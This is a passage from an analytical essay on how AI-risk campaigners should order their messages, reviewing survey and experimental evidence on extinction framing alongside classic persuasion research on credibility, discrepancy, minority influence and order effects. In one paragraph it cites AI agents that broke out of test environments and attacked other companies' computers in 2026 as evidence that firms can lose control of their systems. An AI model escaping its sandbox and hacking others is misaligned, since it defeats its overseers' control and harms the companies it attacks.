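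This is stronger evidence than the MaxDiff ranking because people reacted to what they had read instead of choosing between slogans. Extinction also came last again, in a second country and with a different method. A campaigner who wants signatures next week and has room for one topic should take that seriously.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that scores were set relative to the most effective message, in which case extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If reading about the environment raised willingness by half a point on a seven-point scale, a score of 14 could mean a rise of 0.07 points. If it raised willingness by two points, the rise for extinction would be nearly 0.3. Extinction would be far behind in both cases, but in the first, even the environmental message would have had little effect.

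More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is a better measure than a promise to act, but this figure combines all the groups, regardless of what they read. Small differences between the groups would also be hard to detect. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to divide participants into eight groups. If the trial did so, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups.

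According to the proposal, the group's founder and adviser, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest movement, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Readers may therefore suspect bias in a trial where the environment ranked first. The group registered its plan in advance, which gives some protection, and another team had a similar result. In a preregistered experiment from November 2025, the economist Brodeur and his co-authors found that negative messages about AI and the environment increased support for regulating AI. Trippenbach's survey had no environmental theme, so jobs might not have come first if respondents could have chosen polluted air or scarce water.

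People often name job loss first when pollsters ask what worries them about AI, but in Britain it scored only 58 as a reason to act. This fits with Trippenbach's focus groups, where people said retraining was their own responsibility. A campaigner who chooses an opening from a poll of worries may therefore choose one that people agree with but don't act on.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* lists three things that, according to the trial, turn concern into action: anger, harm happening now, and concern for others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But nobody assigned people to be angry, and those who already disliked AI companies may have been both angrier and readier to sign. If anger does cause action, a speaker could try to bring it into an extinction warning by naming the companies taking the risk, as the campaigner in the first doorstep script did. The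 index can't show whether that would work, which is a separate question from whether extinction warnings work in general.

The post also presents support for two real campaigns as confirmation of the trial's results, but the campaigns differed in effort and chance of winning as well as in topic. PauseAI's biggest protest drew around 300 people to London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. A march takes most of a day, compared with a minute for signing a petition. The petitioners also had a single local decision to stop, which the marchers didn't.

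Some caution about the post is sensible, because it is a summary by someone who was already arguing for one side. It also wrongly credits Trippenbach's team with a psychological barrier about stories needing a hero and a survivor, when the third barrier in their paper is the lack of personal experience. That error doesn't make the trial's scores wrong.

Opponents of the warnings also use this kind of research. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses a large British study of alarming messages, apparently this one. It welcomes the finding that talk of extinction has largely failed, and tells readers to expect many messages about warfare and the environment instead. If a group tests its messages publicly and then campaigns on water use, critics can say it chose the topic because it tested well.

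### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as the "AI ethics" camp complains. If it does, a campaign that opens with extinction does damage even when it succeeds in raising concern about extinction.

In three experiments published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Everyone then said how worried they were about various dangers.

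Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against the extinction frame but acknowledges that these headlines didn't make people less concerned about present harms. People were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

This finding matters to the dispute over how to open because it shows that a theme people rank low can still change what they think. Extinction came last in the MaxDiff survey, yet a few headlines about it raised concern, which is what case A in the invented example would look like. The finding is also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a voter who starts worrying about extinction must stop worrying about chatbots and children.

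The experiments provide fairly good evidence about how individual readers respond, and it favours people who want to talk about extinction. But they don't settle the whole complaint about distraction. Many critics are thinking of the limits on newspapers' space, politicians' time and charities' money. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't spend the same hour on biased hiring software, even if every voter worries about both. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than a year of campaigning.

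Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports preregistered experiments in which people talked with a persuasive chatbot. The conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points, a large effect, but the effects on attitudes and on action apparently weren't correlated. Like the British trial, this suggests that researchers have to count signatures to learn whether a message makes people sign. Hoes and Gilardi's result is therefore compatible with the low score for extinction in Britain, since a headline may leave a reader more worried about extinction but no more inclined to act.

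### Longer messages and friendlier audiences

A headline or slogan leaves out the reasons for a warning, which probably weakens warnings about extinction more than warnings about jobs. Most people can think of reasons a machine might take someone's job, but few can do the same for extinction. Campaigners normally have more than one sentence to explain the reasons.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories about the dangers of AI, which its authors drafted with GPT-4 in June 2023 and then edited. They conclude that vivid stories may be an effective way to highlight the risks, particularly stories that put a human face on them. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test of slogans, however, plain statements of risk about jobs and children beat storytelling.

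Both findings can be right. A story needs a person, a situation and something that goes wrong, and the line about the AI therapist has to fit all that into 14 words. The two tests also measured different things, and a story can make a reader more worried without being the text she would pick as a reason to phone her representative. The test with full stories is more relevant to someone writing a video or a speech, and the test with slogans is more relevant to someone printing a placard.

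On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares had a whole evening to make his case at a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hosted by the Harvard Book Store. *The wrong apocalypse* reports a survey of the audience in which 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 70%.

These figures are far higher than the 27% of American voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. They show that an audience can hear the extinction case at length and largely agree with it afterwards. But the people who chose to attend a weekday evening talk on human extinction were not a random sample of Boston or of the country. Many had probably read the book or followed the subject for years. Those who thought the idea ridiculous stayed at home, and anyone who left halfway is unlikely to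 have filled in a form.

Comparing each person's answers before and after such a talk would remove some of this problem. But people who have just spent an hour with a likeable speaker may give the answer they think he wants, and a listener who already nearly agreed may need only a small push. The researchers would need a second audience, drawn from the same ticket holders, that heard a talk about something else to measure what the talk itself did. They would also need people who hadn't chosen to come if they wanted to measure its effect on the general public.

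Some campaigners now test messages on computer models instead of people. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* offers to do this with 17 models of groups such as journalists, political staffers and members of the public. In one simulated example, a complaint that AI companies have spent $175 million on elections passes from person to person until only a vague idea about banning donations is left. The company says its service isn't polling or a focus group. The service may catch a clumsy phrase cheaply, but its results aren't independent evidence about extinction messages, because the company builds its models on existing research, including the MaxDiff survey and the British trial.

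### How the question changes the answer

How many people say they expect extinction depends on the period a question covers, as well as how strongly it is worded. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so within fifty years.

Some of that difference is simple logic, since anything that happens within ten years also happens within fifty. But far fewer people already accept a warning like Coxon's, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, than accept one with no date. In Rethink Priorities' poll, more than twice as many people believed the claim for the longer period as for the shorter one. A test of an extinction-first message with a deadline may therefore be a poor guide to one without, and vice versa.

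Wording may also explain a reported fall in concern. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey among others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the same foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. These can't both be true of the same question. AI was constantly in the news during those two years, so a drop that large more likely comes from comparing two differently worded questions than from a collapse in public worry. Without seeing both wordings, we can't treat the drop as good evidence that years of extinction warnings have backfired.

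Randomised experiments mostly avoid this problem, because every group answers the same question and only the message differs. But their results go out of date, and all the tests described here came before Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown that followed in September 2026. By then the extinction claim had become more familiar, and people had heard it from employees of the AI companies. People may now rank it higher, or they may be tired of it.

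None of these tests compared the same claims in two different orders. Focus groups from July and August 2026 came closest to testing a whole sequence, and they favoured a script that moves from current problems to future catastrophe (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Order tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, US, October 2025 | Theme and style of one-line messages | Jobs and children ranked highest, extinction lowest | No |
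| Social Change Lab, Britain, March 2026 | Which harm from AI people read about | Willingness to act was highest for the environment and lowest for extinction | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi, US and Britain, 2025 | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms | No |
| Brodeur and co-authors, November 2025 | Messages about AI and the environment | Negative messages raised support for regulation | No |
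| *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 2023 materials | How vividly a text described the risks | Vivid stories looked effective, especially with a human face | No |
| Harvard Book Store event, March 2026 | Nothing, since everyone heard the same talk | Median estimate of extinction was 70% | No |

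## How trust in the speaker limits the size of a claim

The slogans in the October 2025 survey had no identified speaker. When a stranger makes a claim at a voter's door, her opinion of him affects how she judges it. She can ask a relative whether companies are giving entry-level jobs to AI, but if he says AI could kill everyone, she has little to go on besides his argument and her impression of him.

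The argument for building trust first is that listeners judge an alarming claim partly by its source. When a stranger's claim clashes with what a listener believes, she can change her mind or decide that he is a crank, and dismissing him is usually easier. It is harder if he has already told her things that she accepts or that turned out to be right. On this view, the speaker should begin with claims of that kind and raise extinction once she has some reason to believe him.

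Psychologists use the term *source credibility* for how expert and how honest the listener takes the speaker to be. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of experiments and found that credible sources generally persuade more, though credibility can be a liability under certain conditions. Campaigners also start at a disadvantage because their intent to persuade is hard to hide. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, people become harder to convince when they know in advance that someone wants to persuade them about an issue they care about.

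It is much less certain that an unknown speaker can earn trust with small claims and then use it to support an enormous one.

### How far a claim can go

The *discrepancy* of a message is the distance between what the speaker claims and what the listener already believes. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland made it central to the social judgment theory they set out in 1961. In their account, a listener has a range of positions she could accept, a range she rejects, and some in between on which she has no firm view. She moves towards a claim that is a little beyond her own view. A claim deep in the range she rejects seems even more extreme to her than it is, and she hardly moves. As discrepancy grows, persuasion should therefore rise at first, because she has further to move, and then fall. The theory also predicts that people who care deeply about an issue will accept a narrower range of positions.

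Early results conflicted. According to *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985), Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found in 1957 that messages moderately different from people's own views changed their opinions most. Three years later, Philip Zimbardo found that the most different opinions had the greatest effect, but the students in his experiment believed the opinion came from a close friend.

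In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) proposed that credibility explained the conflict. Readers can't argue with the author of an article, so they can resolve a disagreement only by changing their own opinion or thinking less of the author. They have to change their opinion if the author is beyond criticism, but they will start to doubt an author who is only fairly credible when the claim becomes extreme enough.

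To test this, they had students rank stanzas of obscure modern poetry and then read an essay praising a stanza they had ranked low. Some believed the essay was by the poet T. S. Eliot, and others believed it was by a student at a teachers' college. The essay's view of the stanza was slightly, moderately or very different from the reader's. When readers believed Eliot was the author, the essay's influence rose between slight and moderate disagreement and did not fall significantly when the disagreement was large. When they believed the author was a student, its influence peaked at moderate disagreement and then fell.

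In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko suspected that nobody had yet tested a highly credible source with an extreme enough claim. They gave people an essay on how much sleep an adult needs. Each version recommended a different number of hours, from eight down to none, and named either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a local YMCA as its author. The YMCA director changed opinions most when he recommended three hours, and the physiologist when he recommended one. The physiologist's influence dropped sharply when he recommended no sleep, but Nemecek notes that this drop wasn't statistically significant. So the experiment didn't firmly establish that a claim can be too extreme for a very credible source.

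Later studies fit this pattern reasonably well. *The comparative statics and dynamics of beliefs* (2008) describes an experiment with 95 people on how long a criminal should spend in prison. The further a source's recommendation was from what people already thought, the more it influenced them, but only if the source was credible.

In *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, Huang, Fink and Cai (2021) asked 448 people to sentence an armed bank robber. Everyone first saw a guideline of ten years, and most people's own answers were close to it. They then read that a judge had chosen 15, 30 or 50 years. People who read about the 15-year sentence settled on about 11 years, and those who read about 30 or 50 years settled on about 16, according to averages calculated from the results in Huang (2020), *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*. The 50-year sentence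 shifted people's answers no more than the 30-year sentence did, and slightly less after a correction for outliers.

An extreme claim from a judge was inefficient but did not backfire. Only 15 of the 448 ended up below their starting point, and this was no more common after the 50-year sentence than after the others.

### Why credibility moves the peak

The model that Huang and colleagues found best supported treats a person's new belief as a weighted average of her old belief and the speaker's position:

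new belief = (weight of old belief × old belief + weight of message × speaker's position) ÷ (sum of the two weights)

A credible speaker's message starts with more weight, but it loses weight as the claim seems more extreme. A bolder claim therefore pulls the listener's belief towards a more distant position, but with less force. The table shows this with invented numbers. The old belief has a weight of 1, the trusted speaker's message starts at 4 and the less trusted speaker's at 0.5. Both messages lose about 39% of their weight for every ten years between the claim and the old belief.

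| Distance between claim and old belief | Shift caused by trusted speaker | Shift caused by less trusted speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 11.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 30 years | 14.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 40 years | 14.0 years | 2.5 years |

The less trusted speaker shifts people's views most at a distance of about 20 years, and the trusted speaker at between 30 and 40. The trusted speaker also shifts views much further at every distance, so being trusted matters more than choosing the ideal size of claim.

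How extreme a claim seems also depends on what else the listener has heard. In the sentencing experiment, some people read that the longest past sentence for such a robbery was 15 years, and others read that it was 50. The judge's 50-year sentence moved the second group further, to an average of almost 20 years, compared with about 13 for the first group. Similarly, a voter who has heard that several well-known scientists fear extinction may find a campaigner's warning less outlandish than she would have in 2022, even if she doesn't believe the scientists.

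According to Huang and colleagues, Fink and two co-authors found in 1983 that an extreme message followed by a moderate one changed beliefs more than the reverse order, because the moderate message then seemed less extreme. This complicates the advice to start small. But it may not support campaigners who want to open with extinction, since the moderate message was the one that became easier to accept. Hearing about extinction first might make a voter readier to believe the claim about jobs.

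### Start small or start large?

Campaigners can conclude from these experiments that an unknown speaker should start with modest claims, because people can easily dismiss him. A highly credible speaker can start with a very large claim. A Nobel laureate who opens with the harms of chatbots may waste his influence, like the physiologist who recommended seven hours of sleep.

The advice that unknown speakers should make modest claims is weaker than it looks. The YMCA director had no special authority on sleep, yet he was most persuasive when he recommended three hours, five fewer than most people consider normal. But students have little at stake in an essay about sleep, and social judgment theory predicts that people will reject more claims on subjects they care about.

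All these experiments also varied the size of a claim about a single topic, whereas a campaigner who opens with jobs and moves to extinction changes the topic. A closer equivalent of recommending six hours of sleep and then two would be to say first that companies can't fully control their AI systems, and later that this could kill everyone. The experiments don't show that talking about jobs brings the extinction claim any closer to what listeners already believe.

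A speaker can also make the extinction claim smaller. "AI will kill everyone" is further from most people's beliefs than "there is a real chance that AI kills everyone". For the roughly three in ten Americans who already expect extinction or see a high risk of it, the softer version fits what they already believe. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) suggests that speakers who don't accept the title of Soares's book state a milder claim with equal confidence, for example that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

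A speaker's credibility may matter less when the audience is afraid. *Opinion Change as a Function of Stress and Communicator Credibility*, by Sigall and Helmreich, found that the source's credibility affected opinions when people were under little stress but made no significant difference when they were under a lot. An extinction warning that frightens people may therefore depend less on who gives it than an essay about sleep would. But the voters a speaker struggles to persuade are those who find the warning silly, and it doesn't put them under stress.

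A distrusted speaker may still persuade people later. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss the *sleeper effect*, in which a message persuades people more after some time than it did at first. One explanation is that listeners initially discount the message because they suspect the speaker's motives, and later remember the message better than their reason for doubting it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that the effect was stronger when the arguments had made a strong impression at the start, and when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message. This offers some hope to an unknown speaker who opens with extinction and gives good reasons, but much less if listeners leave before hearing them.

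### Borrowing someone else's authority

A campaigner who lacks authority can quote people who have it, as Soares recommends. When someone dismisses the danger, he suggests asking what they think they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field don't. He argues that campaigners don't need to present extinction as a fringe concern when people like these share it.

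Soares found endorsements for his book with Yudkowsky easier to get than he expected. Before publication, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Others who responded included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the geneticist George Church. Soares admits that the evidence is filtered in some ways. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

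These endorsements show that some experienced people find the argument credible, but not that quoting them persuades voters. In the sleep experiment, the laureate spoke for himself, and nobody of similar standing disagreed with him. A campaigner who quotes a laureate on AI may meet a voter who has heard LeCun call the fear overblown. The voter then has to choose between experts she can't assess, and she may choose the more reassuring one.

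The choice of authority matters too. Nemecek describes a 1966 experiment in which people read arguments about the powers of law enforcement, attributed to a prosecutor or a convicted mobster. Both were more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. When they called for stronger law enforcement, the mobster was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. Later experiments found more generally that a message is more persuasive when people didn't expect it from the speaker, unless it is so unexpected that they doubt the speaker really said it.

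Like the mobster calling for more police, an AI researcher who gives up shares to warn about AI is arguing against their own interest. The head of an AI company who warns about AI might seem to be doing the same, but not to listeners who suspect that the warnings are marketing, or to conservatives who distrust technology executives. A retired general may be a better choice for these listeners because he has less to gain, though he has less technical knowledge.

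Borrowed authority can also make a speaker sound arrogant. In the discussion under Soares's post, one commenter objects to treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks she is an idiot or is himself an ideologue. The commenter would state the concern plainly but acknowledge which parts are harder to accept, since "AI is a huge deal" is easier to believe than the claim that an AI might want to take our possessions. Soares agrees that it helps to consider what the listener believes, but thinks a speaker who is sure of the danger shouldn't sound hesitant for fear of seeming overconfident.

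### Conform first or dissent from the start?

A speaker who cannot rely on someone else's authority has to earn their own. In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people earn *idiosyncrasy credits* from a group by following its norms and being useful to it. When they later deviate from the norms, they spend those credits and the group tolerates it. A newcomer who deviates at once has not yet earned that tolerance.

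Hollander tested this in 1960 with groups of engineering students who solved a series of problems together. One member of each group was secretly working for him and was usually right. This man also broke the agreed procedure, for example by speaking out of turn, but at different stages in different groups. He had more influence when he followed the rules at first and broke them later.

This is the closest experimental support for opening with everyday harms, but it doesn't apply directly to campaigning. The man earned his standing by solving problems correctly in front of the group as well as by conforming. A campaigner who tells voters that he also worries about jobs is conforming without having solved a problem for them.

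Serge Moscovici thought conforming first was unnecessary. He pioneered research on *minority influence*, the process by which a few dissenters change the views of a larger group. In an experiment he published with Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969, groups of six named the colours of 36 blue slides. Four people in each group were real participants, and two worked for the researchers.

| What the two confederates said | Share of participants' answers that were "green" |
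|---|---|
| "Green" on all 36 slides | 8.42% |
| "Green" on 24 slides and "blue" on 12 | 1.25% |
| No confederates present | 0.25% |

About a third of the participants facing a consistent minority said "green" at least once, so two strangers with no credits had shifted some people's answers about something plainly visible. The effect was small, since more than nine in ten answers remained "blue", and it mostly disappeared when the confederates answered inconsistently.

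Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) argue that people who disagree with a minority try hard to work out what it could be seeing. They avoid agreeing openly because that would make them deviants too, so any change is more likely to appear in private. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* also describes minority influence as slow and private, citing the campaign for women's right to vote as an example. If this is right, a survey taken just after an extinction warning could miss some of its effect.

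A campaigner who talks about jobs for a year before he mentions extinction doesn't contradict himself, since he can worry about both. In this he differs from the wavering confederates, who contradicted themselves about the same kind of slide. Seeming inconsistent is a smaller risk for him than being asked why he took so long to bring up extinction.

Macmillan's *7.4 Minority Influence* stresses that dissenters run an extraordinary risk of social rejection. In the laboratory, people who thought the dissenting confederates were fools still had to sit through all 36 slides with them. A voter who thinks the same of a dissenter can stop listening, and then she won't make the effort to understand what the dissenter sees.

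Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom compared the two strategies in 1982. In some of their student groups, a dissenter went along with the majority at first and disagreed later, as Hollander advised. In others, he disagreed throughout, as Moscovici advised. Both strategies influenced the majority. Conforming first worked better in groups of men, but it had no clear advantage in groups of women.

That gives campaigners some reason to build up credit first, but it does not suggest that opening with dissent is hopeless. The dissenters in that study also disagreed about ordinary matters that a group could discuss in one sitting. Neither Hollander nor Moscovici tested a claim as large as human extinction.

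### A budget for strange claims

People who recruit others to work on catastrophic risks have an informal version of Hollander's theory. They think a listener will accept only a limited number of strange ideas from one speaker. She may accept one from someone she has just met, but probably not three.

Campaigners who prefer to open with everyday harms can use this limit to argue for raising extinction later. Listeners don't need to trust a speaker to accept claims about jobs, so he can make several before he makes one that depends on their trust. Some recruiters draw almost the opposite lesson. If a speaker can persuade someone of only one strange idea, they say, it should be that extinction is a serious possibility, and he should cut everything else. They would leave out the moral philosophy about people who might live millions of years from now, because someone who expects a catastrophe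 in her own lifetime doesn't need it. The same reasoning applies to scenarios about paperclips and swarms of tiny machines.

Other recruiters doubt that people will accept only a fixed amount of strangeness from a speaker. A person who accepts one strange idea often becomes more willing to consider a second, especially if the first gives her a reason to care about it. Someone convinced that future generations matter, for example, has a reason to study what might prevent them from existing. If so, a strange idea can make the next one easier to accept, which everyday claims can't do because they aren't strange.

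All of this comes from people's experience of running courses and talking to newcomers, many of whom had signed up because they enjoy unusual arguments. No experiment has measured such a budget. Cutting unnecessary strange ideas is still good advice, because each one gives the listener another reason to stop listening, whichever claim the speaker opens with.

### What a correct claim is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much trust a speaker should gain from being right. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers and does not describe how voters think.

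Suppose a voter meets a speaker and puts the chance that he is reliable at 0.5. He makes modest claims about AI, such as that a certain company will replace some of its support staff within a year. Reliable speakers get claims like this right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 60%. After three correct claims, the chance that he is reliable is

(0.5 × 0.9³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.6³) = 0.729 ÷ 0.945 ≈ 0.77

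Now suppose that he sticks to claims that both kinds of speaker always get right, such as that chatbots sometimes make mistakes.

| Correct claims so far | Trust after modest claims | Trust after claims nobody gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Soft claims build trust in a speaker only when they could have been wrong. In the last column, her trust would stay at 0.50 even if he were right a hundred times, because a crank would have been right too.

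Campaigners who open with everyday harms usually choose jobs and children because listeners already agree with them about those harms, but that agreement limits how much trust they can gain by raising them. A voter who already believes that AI threatens jobs learns almost nothing about a campaigner's judgement when he says so. She may learn that he shares her concerns, which adds some credibility, because credibility depends on honesty as well as expertise. To show judgement, he would have to predict something she doubts and turn out to be right.

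Bolder claims can build trust faster but carry more risk. Suppose reliable speakers get a bold claim right 70% of the time and unreliable ones only 20%. One correct bold claim raises trust from 0.50 to 0.78, slightly more than three correct modest claims do, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.27. Modest claims also carry risk. If a speaker gets three right and the fourth wrong, trust falls from 0.77 to 0.46, below where it started.

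Even a voter who now trusts the speaker may not trust him about extinction. Being right about call centres shows that he follows the labour market and doesn't exaggerate, but not that he understands how a superintelligent system would behave. If she thinks it equally likely that reliability on jobs and on superintelligence go together or that they are unrelated, his three correct claims raise her trust in him on superintelligence only to about 0.64.

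Some everyday claims are more relevant to extinction than others. A speaker who warned in 2025 that AI agents would break out of their test environments and attack other companies' computers would have been proved right by the hacks of summer 2026. Those hacks showed that companies can lose control of their systems, which is close to the extinction argument. The warning would also have been easy for many people to accept, since most Americans in the October ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking. Hacking therefore looks like a better opening than jobs for a speaker who plans to raise extinction later, although no test has compared the two.

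### When the disaster doesn't come

Speakers who warn of extinction can't gain trust by being proved right, because no one would survive, but they can lose trust if people come to see the warning as another false alarm about the end of the world.

Most research on false alarms concerns the weather, where warnings are frequent enough to study. In 2009, Simmons and Sutter compared American tornado warnings with casualties. About three-quarters of these warnings are false alarms. Where false alarms had been more common, later tornadoes killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, probably because people had become slower to take shelter.

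Dow and Cutter found a different result for hurricanes. They surveyed people on the coast of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, including some who had left home for a storm that did little damage there. These false alarms had little effect on whether people said they would leave again. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days, so they can see that the danger was real and that the storm turned away. People seem to forgive a warning that proved wrong if they can see why it was reasonable.

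False alarms about AI are harder to forgive in this way, because the public can't watch a catastrophe approach and miss. Incidents such as the agent hacks may partly serve as visible near misses. A speaker can also give a probability instead of a flat prediction. LeClerc and Joslyn found in 2015 that false alarms made people less likely to trust and follow forecasts of freezing roads, but people made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

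Giving a probability neither hurts nor helps a speaker's credibility much, because one outcome rarely proves it right or wrong. If he says there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and everyone is alive at the end, he hasn't been shown wrong, but neither has anyone who put the chance at zero. A flat prediction with a date is riskier, and campaigners who fear extinction can make that mistake about everyday harms too. If someone tells voters in 2026 that half of all office jobs will be gone by 2028 and they aren't, he will have to explain a false alarm, perhaps just when he had planned to bring up extinction.

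## What research on order has found

Psychologists have studied the effect of order since 1925, when Frederick Lund gave college students two documents on opposite sides of an issue. The document they read first had more influence, whichever side it took. In 1950 another researcher found that the later argument had more influence. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale took up the question, and according to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found that the first message had more influence, others found that the last did, and some found no difference.

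### First or last within a message

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed in 1959 that timing could explain part of the conflict. They edited the transcripts of a lawsuit over a defective vaporiser to separate the plaintiff's material from the defendant's, according to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*. Some people got the second side's case straight after the first, and others got it a week later. Within each group, some gave their opinion at once and others after a further week.

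| | Opinion given at once | Opinion given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Second side straight after the first** | No clear advantage | First side had the advantage |
| **Second side a week after the first** | Second side had the advantage | No clear advantage |

Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and forgetting didn't account for their opinions, even though the first side's case had faded by the time people heard the second a week later.

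These results apply best to a debate. If voters hear a warning about AI and the industry's reply on the same evening and vote weeks later, speaking first should help. The results apply less well to two claims by one speaker, because the plaintiff and the defendant contradicted each other, while warnings about jobs and extinction don't. If the pattern did carry over, it would slightly favour opening with extinction, since a voter hears both claims within two minutes and votes much later.

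Research on how people judge one another points the other way. LibreTexts notes that first impressions count for much more when people judge a person than when they judge a presentation. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of someone's traits, from "intelligent" to "envious". People who heard the list in reverse formed a worse opinion of the person. A voter who answers the door to a campaigner is likewise judging him as well as his claim. If his first sentence, about extinction, sounds mad to her, his sensible remarks about entry-level jobs may not repair the impression. This is a fair argument against opening with extinction to a sceptical stranger, although Asch's evidence is limited because his listeners judged an imaginary person from six adjectives.

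Speech researchers have also tested whether to begin with the strongest argument or build up to it, which they call climax order. Daniel O'Keefe, who has reviewed this work, says climax order might help a little on average, but that the benefit is "likely so small as to be negligible" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Message*).

It isn't clear which of the two AI scripts has climax order. In this research, "strongest" means most persuasive, and Americans ranked messages about jobs well above messages about extinction. By that standard, the script that opens with jobs puts its strongest material first, although it seems to build up because extinction is the graver claim. These experiments also arranged several arguments for a single conclusion, whereas job losses are hardly a reason to believe that AI could kill everyone. Order could also matter far more on a doorstep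 than O'Keefe's summary suggests, because listeners can leave early.

### Threat before remedy, or after

Most warnings describe a danger and then say what to do about it. Arthur Cohen tested this sequence with students in 1957. Information about a solution persuaded them more when he first made them feel a need for one, presumably because a solution seems pointless to someone who hasn't noticed a problem. The order made less difference for students who enjoyed thinking things through.

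Later health research found that the better order depends on how upsetting the threat is. In *Sequencing the threat and recommendation components of persuasive messages*, Brown and West showed students a message against heavy drinking, with either mildly or very distressing pictures. The mild version was more persuasive when the threat came before the recommendation. The very distressing version was more persuasive when the recommendation came first, partly because students then spent longer on the threat. Brown and West think that knowing what to do made people less inclined to look away.

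The order of a warning doesn't always affect how persuasive it is. Researchers wrote two leaflets on smoking and cervical cancer, one opening with the threat and the other with how to respond to it. Women remembered more about whichever came first, but the leaflets were about equally persuasive.

If Brown and West's result holds for AI, a campaigner might do better to open with a recommendation than with jobs or extinction. He could say, "Congress can stop companies from building machines they can't control, and a call from you would help," and then explain that such machines could kill everyone. This order should suit a voter who finds the subject frightening, but it should be worse for one who finds it silly, because she feels no distress and would first need a reason to think there is a problem. The students in the study could also follow the recommendation on their own, whereas a voter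 who phones Congress depends on legislators to act.

The communication researcher Robin Nabi studies *emotional flow*, the change from one emotion to another as a message unfolds. In a well-made fear appeal, the threat arouses fear and the remedy then arouses hope. Nabi suggests that this shift may itself persuade, because fear holds attention and hope gives people a reason to act. To test this, a researcher would have to present the same material in both orders, because an experiment that only adds a hopeful ending can't separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the extra information.

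The idea still exposes a weakness in the jobs script. If the campaigner spends ninety seconds on jobs and the last thirty on extinction, time runs out just when the voter is most frightened. Opening with extinction leaves more time for the hopeful part, but a campaigner who prefers to begin with jobs could fix the problem by cutting the jobs material to a sentence or two.

### Small favours before large ones

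The best-known research on starting small is on the *foot-in-the-door technique*, in which someone asks for a small favour and, once the person has done it, asks for a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in 1966 by phoning housewives in Palo Alto, California, with a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked each woman to let a team of five or six men into her home for two hours to list everything in her cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% said yes, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the large request.

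A third group had agreed to answer the questions, but the caller never asked them. In this group 33.3% accepted the men's visit, only four more women out of 36 than in the group with no earlier call. This matters for opening with everyday harms, because a voter who nods at a remark about jobs has likewise agreed to something without doing anything.

In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of them for a small favour.

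| Earlier small favour | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |

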